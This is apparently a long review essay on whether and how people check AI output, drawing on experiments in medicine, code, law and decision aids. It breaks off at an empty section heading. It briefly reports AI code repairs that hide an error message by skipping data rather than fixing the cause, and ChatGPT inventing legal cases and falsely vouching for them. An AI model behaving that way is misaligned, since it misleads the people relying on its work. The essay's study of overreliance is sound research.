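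Fok and Weld make the related argument that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, an explanation that takes little effort to use may still not help. The influential words shown in the hotel-review experiment take a second to read, but nobody can confirm from them that a review is fake. A line drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

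For the citation tool, a useful explanation would be the sentence in each paper that supports the claim, with its page number. Suppose this cuts a check from ten minutes to one, and a missed error still takes 600 minutes to fix. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, and with the same uniform prior, the researcher should now stop after about 600 clean checks instead of about 60. She still spends about ten hours checking, but she covers ten times as many references. She still has to find the sentence in the paper, because the tool could invent a quotation as easily as a reference, and a real sentence can mislead out of context.

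Other research that *AI Watchdog* cites fits the same idea. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and even less when they saw all of it. Users of an AI for data analysis were better at verifying its work when it split the task into goals and assumptions they could edit.

The usual way to make a chatbot's answers easier to check is to add links to sources. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people outside the medical professions eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an answer that a language model had written in advance, links, and a Google search panel. Half of the answers were wrong. People who were given nothing more clicked a link on about 56% of questions and searched on about 34%. They got 66% of the questions right, compared with the 50% they would have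 got by accepting every answer, but they still agreed with about half of the wrong answers. One participant, who reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, got half the questions right, no better than guessing. Some links were broken or irrelevant, so people could see from them that the model made mistakes but couldn't use them to check its answers.

How hard it is to check an AI's output also depends on who is checking. *Alignment Debt* surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do to make AI tools usable, and 84.6% said they cross-check AI output against other sources, most often Google. Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% cross-checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. People who complained of slow or weak internet connections checked less than others (80.7% against 87.2%). That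 difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because checking online relies on the same poor connection. The respondents were mostly young, educated and daily users of AI, so checking is probably harder for many people the survey didn't reach. For someone on a slow connection, a chatbot that includes the relevant passage in its answer may help more than one that links to it.

### Making people stop first

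Cognitive forcing features make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In one common version, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which makes any disagreement obvious and gives them a natural moment to check. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. But in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues reported that participants often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. This matters outside the laboratory, where people can turn such features off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

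Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None of the three kinds of forcing tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those designers most want to reach.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ways of forcing people to think before they judge longer AI-written work. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the draft followed the faulty plan. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a step of the plan, some had to say what would change if the plan's most important step failed, and some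 had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if question, but no forcing group did significantly better than the control group. Dropout may also have affected the result. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn, so the groups must have started at about the same size, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If less patient people dropped out, those who stayed may have been more careful from the start.

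However, in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with *less* accurate feedback than no question. This may be due to a coding mistake. The adjusted figures exactly reverse the raw order of the four groups, and they also show people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, where the raw figures show them doing worse. Both reversals would follow if wrong feedback had been coded as right in the statistical model. In that case the adjusted result would support the assumptions question, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

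Checkpoints in a workflow are a milder form of forcing. CoSLR, an AI system for literature reviews, stops so that the researcher can approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report. In the short trial mentioned earlier (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*), 63 people used the system for about 15 minutes, and nobody finished a review. Asked to rate their trust in summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 22 gave a 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 gave a 1 or 2. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't observe whether people checked anything, so the trial can't show whether the checkpoints improved checking. It does suggest that going through checkpoints doesn't convince everyone that checking is necessary.

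A CoSLR user can in principle get past each checkpoint with one confirmation. At the stages where an error would do the most harm, Islam and colleagues propose requiring the user to do more, such as open a cited source or compare particular claims with the evidence. This seems sensible because the user has to do the check, not just say whether she is satisfied.

In *Check the box!* (2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers had built three errors into the dashboard for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it didn't recognise. Participants had to open the pages about individual applicants to find these errors. Those who spent longer on these pages, clicked more and opened more of them also chose better applicants, with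 correlations between .28 and .49. This is fairly direct evidence linking more intensive checking to better decisions, but it doesn't prove that the checking caused them, because more able or more motivated participants may have both checked more and chosen better.

Prompting people to check more had less effect. One group read that systems like this make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. For the first job, they opened an average of about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second job, they spent more time reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where none of the planted errors was visible. They chose no better than the control group (4.4 right out of five for each job, against 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second), but they rated their own decisions more highly. The task may have been too easy to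 show much improvement. Another group read that they were legally required to verify the dashboard's assessments and were responsible for the decision. They checked no more than the control group.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a one-sentence reminder to verify a language model's advice and adapt it to the problem. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Answering alone first is a mild form of forcing, but the control group still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. The reminder lowered this to 44% without reducing how much of the right advice people followed. It didn't reliably improve how people used advice about the jars.

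The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder can only have led them to reread the question and the advice more carefully. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer.

They also tested a stronger kind of forcing, in which the advice gave the reasoning but not the final answer. For the jars, people had to do the last calculation themselves, and many evidently didn't bother. When the advice would have improved their estimate, they moved towards it 67% of the time, compared with 91% in the control group. Forcing can therefore discourage people from using good advice by making it too much work.

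### Showing people where to look

Uncertainty displays are meant to show where the AI is unsure, so that people with time to check only a few claims can choose which ones. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays on their medical questions. One group saw a single bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw shading behind individual words, darker where the model had been less sure.

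None of the displays improved accuracy. The word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% of questions to 73%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but with it people clicked links on about 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%.

People with the diagram aimed their searches better. They searched on about 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong, while people without any display didn't search reliably more when the AI was wrong. People with the diagram also got about as many answers right with fewer checks, but they took no less time, and they had replaced some of their independent checking with studying the model's own account of its uncertainty.

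A display can direct checks only as well as its scores track errors, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Word shading also reflects how sure the model was of its wording, so it can show a common myth as certain and a correct word as uncertain because another word would have been correct too. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting uncertain words, and participants rated that advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. Phrasing may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal mention of uncertainty did.

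Even confidence scores that track errors may have little effect. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 56 students steer a simulated ship with an automated aid that advised them which way to turn to avoid a collision. Half of them also saw the aid's confidence in its advice. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the aid or how safely they steered.

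The displayed confidence may be part of the reason. It ran only from 65% to 80%, although the aid was wrong about two times in five on the hardest problems and never wrong on the easiest. The students could therefore see which problems were harder but not how much harder. Because the aid was right more often than not even on the hardest problems, a student had reason to override it only if she could see for herself that the turn was bad.

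Another approach is to tell people about a system's limits before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK rate 15 predictions by an AI that judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Before they began, one group saw no example predictions, and other groups saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo can change the prediction a lot.

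Only this last disclosure made much difference compared with seeing no examples. It affected people's ratings of single predictions but not their answers to a general trust questionnaire, and whether it improved calibration depended on which measure of the AI's performance the researchers used as the standard. Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because participants never learned the true diagnoses. They also only gave ratings, and never had to accept, reject or check a prediction. Knowing that blur can mislead the AI is most useful to people who then check whether the photo is blurred.

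### Practice with failures

The life-support experiments showed that people who meet a failure in training get better at catching that kind of failure but not others. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that people need to catch. For the citation tool, these are invented papers, real papers on another subject, papers that contradict the claim, and lists that leave out an important study.

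Learning about automation bias may also help. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which some people learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify what the system told them. They did better than people who were only prompted to verify. But crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

The effects of training fade, and a very reliable system gives people little practice at catching errors afterwards. *Check the box!* suggests building deliberate errors into working systems and pointing out the ones that users miss. This would keep errors common enough for people to expect them and would show how many they catch. Someone has to make sure that the missed ones do no harm. Users also need to learn afterwards which errors were deliberate, or they will think the system is worse than it is.

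Users can also learn what a system takes into account. In another experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students learned that the ship aid now weighed a navigation rule that favours turning right. They followed correct advice to turn left, against the rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study, and they followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85%. But the explanation may not have caused these differences, because the researchers had also changed the aid to include the rule and the two studies used different students. The students followed correct advice about turns only 72% of the time, so they could barely tell it from wrong advice.

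### Better judgement or only more caution?

The table shows how often people followed right and wrong advice in the experiments that reported both. The first figure in each cell is for the control group and the second is for the people who had the aid.

| Aid | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 10 → 27 |
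| Highlighted uncertain words, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 10 → 14 |
| Final answer left out, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 10 → 21 |
| Shaded words, medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% | 31 → 31 |
| Diagram of arguments, medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% | 31 → 30 |
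| One score per answer, medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% | 31 → 22 |
| Confidence display, ship steering (Pharmer and colleagues) | 75% → 76% | 51% → 61% | 23 → 16 |

An aid improves discrimination if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Only the reminder did so with statistical significance (p = .04). Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons, so one significant result could easily be luck. Highlighting mostly made people more cautious about all advice, and the shading made them agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Where the gap narrowed, the change could also be chance.

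Explanations that are easy to check and training with real failures seem more likely to improve discrimination, because they give people evidence or skill that helps them tell right output from wrong. Cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, but committing to an answer doesn't give people new information about which answer is right, so I expect it to help mainly those who already know enough to judge. General warnings can get people to check more, but in the personnel experiment the extra checking didn't lead to better choices.

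An aid that only makes people more cautious can still be useful, depending on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 100 logic questions and reacts to highlighting as the participants did. If the AI is right on 50 of them, as in the experiment, highlighting leads her to follow about 9 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. If the AI is right on 90, she follows about 2 fewer wrong answers and 13 fewer right ones. In that case, highlighting helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Experiments in which half of the advice is wrong therefore make caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

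## What does checking achieve in high-stakes work?

Many of the experiments so far tested people on unfamiliar tasks where a wrong answer did no harm. Doctors, programmers and lawyers know their subjects, and an error they pass on can harm other people. They can still check much of what an AI gives them by looking at the scan again, running the code or looking up the case. Some of these checks catch far more errors than others.

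### A second look at an image

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a commercial AI did the first reading in about half of the cases and a radiologist did it in the rest. Four other radiologists then read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the boxes the first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept, remove or add boxes.

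The results cover 1,760 second readings, each of one breast by one radiologist, with AI and human first readers pooled. In 52 readings the first reader had missed a cancer, and the second reader found it in 20. In 394 the first reader had raised a false alarm, and the second reader cleared 193. But the second readers also raised 55 new false alarms and dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but the share of cancers found rose only from 86% to 88%, because the 13 dismissed cancers offset most of the 20 that second readers found.

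The second readers' odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person. This extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's many false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% after an AI first reading and 85.0% after a human one. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI. Cancer was also far more common in the sample than in ordinary screening, where about six women in a thousand have it, and radiologists may look less carefully for cancer when it is rare.

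In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and in 93 of those 120 (78%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. That percentage can overstate blind acceptance, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong to match the AI's, while 477 changed from wrong to right when pathologists used the AI.

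So the pathologists and the AI mostly failed on the same tissue samples, and the National Academies report warned that neither can correct the other in that situation. Even a conscientious reviewer adds little there. Still, the pathologists can have started with the right diagnosis in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so they abandoned at least three in ten of those right diagnoses for the AI's wrong one.

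In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for an inaccurate one from the AI about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

### Does seniority protect?

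*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, which was sometimes deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For the cases with cancer, the rate fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years barely changed, at 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

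All the senior residents had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the experiment can't separate years of experience from training in this task. The residents read descriptions that ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had approved, instead of interpreting images. The evidence against the AI's estimate was therefore already written out, which probably made it easier for someone with the right training to use.

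An earlier experiment with real mammograms had a less comforting result. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of even very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%, and lowered that of inexperienced readers more, from 79.7% to 19.8%. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led the radiologists to trust the later ones.

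Senior clinicians can also be too sceptical. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the diagnoses differed, senior residents switched to the AI's answer 84% of the time and professors 66% of the time. Of all the switches, 96% led to a correct diagnosis. The professors rejected the AI's answer 26 times and were right in only 11 of those cases.

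The people who gain most from AI advice are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that gives the tool only to specialists gets more reliable checking but less benefit from the advice.

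### When checking means diagnosing again

To confirm a diagnosis from a list of symptoms and test results, a doctor has to consider the alternatives and work out which findings fit each one. This is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of this kind of checking with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary medical sources as they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

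Three assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about 28 points, if the sound recommendations helped both groups equally. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial that used some of the same methods, found that showing physicians ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation by three other models raised their scores by 7.6 points.

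These trials can't show how often physicians would have made the same mistake without the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a good way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI listened and proposed diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations.

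When the AI's proposal was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the proposal and 38.8% of the time if not. More than two-thirds of the apparent overreliance might have happened anyway, because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the AI helped: the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without, though consultations with it took 10.7% longer. One of the researchers is affiliated with the AI's maker, and the cases were chosen to be hard.

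How the AI presents its reasoning may make a slow check easier. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses were barely more accurate than those without AI. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats.

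This seems to support giving readers explanations they can follow and test. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 65% for the top item on the list). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Some of the benefit, and possibly most of it, came from more accurate advice.

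Software can now draft medical notes from speech in a consultation, and reviewing these drafts is slow but effective. *For the record*, a review of this technology, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in such drafts from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians spent an average of four and a half minutes editing each draft. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said independently of the software, but reviewers have trouble noticing what a draft leaves out because nothing prompts them to remember it.

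### Code that runs

People can test AI-written code in seconds by running it, and just over half of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected from researchers mention doing so. Running code reliably exposes errors that stop the program, such as a misspelled command or a missing file. It also exposes absurd results, but it can't expose an error that produces a believable number.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI for code to calculate the average age of 200 patients. The ages of 190 are known and average 60. For the other ten, the data file contains −9, a common marker for a missing value. If the code treats −9 as an age, it runs without an error message and gives a plausible average of 56.6. Running the code again gives the same answer, so rerunning has a detection rate of zero for this error.

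She could find the error by running the code on a made-up file of four patients, one with a missing age, and comparing the result with an average she works out by hand. Some of the researchers did this, and one described creating two small files "for which the answer was easily determined". But such a test only covers the problems its author thinks to include, so the code would pass if none of her four patients had a missing age.

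Running the code is the weakest check when the AI was asked to repair it. An AI asked to get rid of an error message can fix the cause or just stop the message from appearing, for example by skipping every row of data that triggers it. The code runs either way. In 31 of the 88 accounts of repairs, running the code was the only check the researcher mentioned. The same was true of 7 of the 59 accounts of mathematical and scientific computing, where more people compared results with published values or worked through the equations. For plots, looking at the result may be enough, since a researcher who asks for thicker lines can see whether they are thicker.

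Four of the checks that O'Brien and colleagues list clearly use evidence from outside the exchange with the AI: consulting documentation or published work, comparing with a known result, asking a colleague, and calculating by hand. At most 99 of the 506 usable accounts, or about one in five, mention any of these checks. The true share is probably higher, since people wrote briefly and may have left checks out.

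Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation of the code was unrelated to which checks they reported or how many. It was higher among those who were more confident in the AI (a correlation of .33) and in their ability to do the task alone (.30). So a researcher may feel that she has checked well because she already trusted the tool.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code*, studied what makes students stop checking. They surveyed 294 students at one Chinese university and interviewed eleven. Students who thought checking was often unnecessary, for instance because they believed code that passes its tests can go straight into a project, reported understanding less of the AI's code line by line before using it. This link held up in every reanalysis. The number of kinds of task a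 student gave to AI was not linked to how closely the student read the code. Because the survey took place at one time, it is unclear whether the belief leads students to check less or whether they adopt it to justify not checking.

Passing tests is better evidence than a successful run, but only for the situations that the tests cover. One interviewee found a program that produced the correct output even though its internal logic was wrong, and noticed the error only by reading all of the code. Such a program may fail when the input changes. Tests can miss security flaws in a similar way, because a program can work correctly for honest users and still let an attacker in.

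In the interviews, ten of the eleven students described having an AI check the code, sometimes the same model that wrote it. Only five described checking it themselves. Only two of O'Brien and colleagues' 506 accounts from 2025 mention a second AI tool. The two groups differ in country and method, but the contrast suggests that people have begun to delegate checking as well as writing. A second model can catch errors, but the student has to decide how much to trust it.

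The pattern by seniority differed from the one in radiology. First- and second-year students reported understanding the most AI code line by line, and third- and fourth-year students the least. The junior group had only 33 people, and older students may have larger projects to finish. Older students may also decide how closely to check code based on its purpose, as did several interviewees, who read everything in code for an algorithm competition but only ran code for a web page.

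Neither study planted errors or looked at the code, so neither shows how many mistakes these checks caught. The best evidence on that is the Anthropic test described earlier, in which fewer than one in seven testers refused a dangerous command.

### Cases that do not exist

Lawyers can easily check whether a cited case exists by typing its name into a legal database, but some still submit citations to invented cases.

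The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. In 2023 his lawyers filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research later said he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of them was real, and it replied that the cases could be found in the main legal databases. A second lawyer read the document for flow and grammar and signed it without looking up any of the cases. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the cases after this warning.

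Checking would have been well worth the cost. If looking up a case takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it costs $10. With a $5,000 fine at stake, checking saves money on average if more than one citation in 500 is invented, or more than one in 100 if only a fifth of invented cases lead to a fine. But whether checking seems worthwhile depends on the error rate a person expects, and this lawyer evidently thought it was zero.

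The filings continued even as the story spread and ignorance became a poor excuse. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and it had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involve people representing themselves. The database can't be used to work out how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings rely on AI, and it leaves out invented citations that no court noticed.

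Later cases suggest that people also skip the check because each assumes somebody else has done it. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client. In the same year a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but with several names on it, the document looked as if several people had reviewed it.

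Courts have mostly relied on duties that lawyers already had. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The London court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, and that the heads of law firms must take practical steps to make sure they do. Some judges have gone further. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that they would either not use AI to draft filings or have a person check the text against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. A federal appeals court covering Texas considered its own certification rule but dropped it in 2024.

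As with research papers, looking up a court case shows only that it exists. To catch an invented quotation from a real case, someone has to read the decision, which takes longer.

### Why the fields differ

| Work | The check | Effort for one check | When a missed error comes to light | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image | Look at the image again | Low | Months or years later | The patient |
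| Long diagnosis | Work through the alternatives | High | Days to years later, if at all | The patient |
| AI-written code | Run it | Very low | At once if it crashes, perhaps never if the result is plausible | Whoever relies on the result |
| Legal citation | Look up the case | Very low | Often within weeks, when the other side looks | The client and the lawyer |

The court cases show that lawyers sometimes fail to check AI output, even though they have a duty to check it and checking is easier for them than for researchers who write code or physicians making diagnoses. If ease alone determined how reliably people check, lawyers would be the most reliable and diagnosing physicians the least. Doctors also have a duty to check, while most people who write code for research do not. Nobody has measured checking in the three fields in a comparable way, so it's hard to say how much difference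 the duty makes. In the personnel experiment described earlier, telling people that they were legally required to verify the AI's assessments had no effect on how much they checked.

A duty to check has a clearer effect on who is held responsible when an error gets through. In research, a coding error may go unnoticed until another group tries to reproduce the result. O'Brien and colleagues note that journals have had to retract published findings in healthcare and public policy because of such errors.

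Feedback probably matters more for learning. If a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the opposing side has every reason to look it up, so the error is likely to surface quickly and in public. A radiologist who dismisses a cancer may not find out for years. Sossavi and colleagues needed two years of normal follow-up to establish which women in their study had no cancer. Radiologists therefore can't learn from their own results how far to trust an AI unless someone collects those results for them.

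Time pressure affects all three fields. One researcher told O'Brien and colleagues that the longer the work on a piece of code went on, "the less I read it". AI can add to this pressure by producing more text, code and suggestions than the same people can read. If an employer sets new targets that use up all the time saved on drafting, no time is left for checking.

### When a human review counts as a check

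Rules for risky uses of AI often require a human to review the output, on the assumption that the reviewer will stop the errors. In the mammogram study, the second readers found only 38% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, and they dismissed 4% of the cancers that the first reader had marked. A review can make a good system worse. If the second readers kept the same habits while the first reader improved, they would dismiss more cancers than they found once the first reader missed fewer than about one cancer in ten, though their habits might well change with a better first reader.

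Review can still be useful. It cleared about half of the false alarms, sparing healthy women more tests. But an organisation should find out what its reviewers catch before relying on them, and a rule that only requires human review doesn't make it do so.

To count as verification, a review first needs evidence from a source other than the AI. Judge Starr's order is a good model because it named the sources. The lawyer who signed the Avianca document had reviewed it in the ordinary sense, and would have satisfied a rule that asked only for human review. For code, the independent source might be a known result or a small data set with a hand-calculated answer. For a diagnosis, it could be an opinion the doctor writes down before seeing the AI's, which is a form of the forcing described earlier.

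The rule should also specify what the reviewer looks for. Reviewers are better at correcting what is on the page than at noticing what is missing, so someone who reviews a medical note should also compare it with her own short list of what the patient reported. If she can't review every output, the rule has to specify how to choose the ones she reviews, and some should be chosen at random.

Checking also depends on who reviews and how much time they have. In Atman and colleagues' study, the senior residents would have been good reviewers of the AI's risk estimates, but the junior residents would have been poor ones. A hospital can assess possible reviewers by having them do some cases without the AI. If they fail on the same cases as the AI, as the lung pathologists mostly did, adding another reviewer like them won't help much, but a different test might. The rule should limit how many items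 one person reviews in a day, and reviewers need the authority to reject an output without having to justify the delay.

Finally, somebody has to measure whether the review works. The life-support experiments showed that a signature or a log of opened files is not enough. Planted errors are a better measure if they are as subtle as the AI's real ones, and the organisation should also count how often reviewers reject correct output. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing as many as 14% of such errors, by the same arithmetic as for 20 clean checks, so the testing has to continue. The rule also needs to set a minimum detection rate and a response when reviewers fall below it, such as a smaller workload, more training or withdrawing the AI from that task.

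## What can trust rest on when the user cannot check the answer?

A reviewer can stop an error only if she can recognise it. Some AI systems now answer certain questions better than the people who would have to review the answers, and some answers take more time to check than the task justifies. In these cases, any good reason the user has to trust the system must come mostly from something other than her own checks.

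### What a physician's disagreement is worth

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that starts from a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. They tested it on 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published because they were difficult and instructive. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right on 83.2% of them, compared with 36.1% for general physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 records of emergency patients, the system scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

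Suppose a physician and the system disagree about a patient like those in the journal. How often each is then right depends on whether they tend to fail on the same patients, but the two scores set limits. If the physician is right only where the AI is also right, her dissenting diagnosis is never correct. If she is right on every case that the AI gets wrong, hers is correct in 21% of disagreements and the AI's in 79%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the figures are 9% and 76%, and in the remaining disagreements both are wrong. (All this assumes that they never make the same wrong diagnosis.)

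A physician who always replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own would therefore do much more harm than good. Her disagreement is also weak evidence that the AI is wrong. The AI is wrong on 17% of all the journal cases and on 21% to 26% of those where she disagrees. Her disagreement is somewhat stronger evidence on the emergency cases, where the AI is wrong on 20% overall and on 27% to 37% of those where she disagrees.

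Her disagreement is worth more if she can give a reason for it, such as a symptom the AI never asked about or a test that would settle the matter. She may also be able to check an answer she could not have found herself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes a hospital patient who had swallowed hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted it, and a laboratory test supported the diagnosis. Few physicians would think of that question, but any physician can ask it once the AI suggests it. Cases are harder when no quick question or safe test will confirm the diagnosis.

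The comparison also left out cases in which a physician could have been right to disagree with the system because nothing serious was wrong. None of the journal's patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. The emergency records covered only patients whom the hospital had admitted. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals usually send cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, and that the researchers compared the system with neither.

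The reference diagnoses needed checking too. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them (18%), according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. That rate is close to the system's apparent error rate on such cases. Some of the corrections may have been minor, but if serious mistakes were as common in the other records, neither side's score on the emergency cases would be precise.

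These weaknesses mostly limit what the study can show about ordinary patients. On the hard cases, a generalist who scores 47 points below the system has little reason to prefer her own answer, but she still needs a reason to accept the system's.

### Relying on other people's checks

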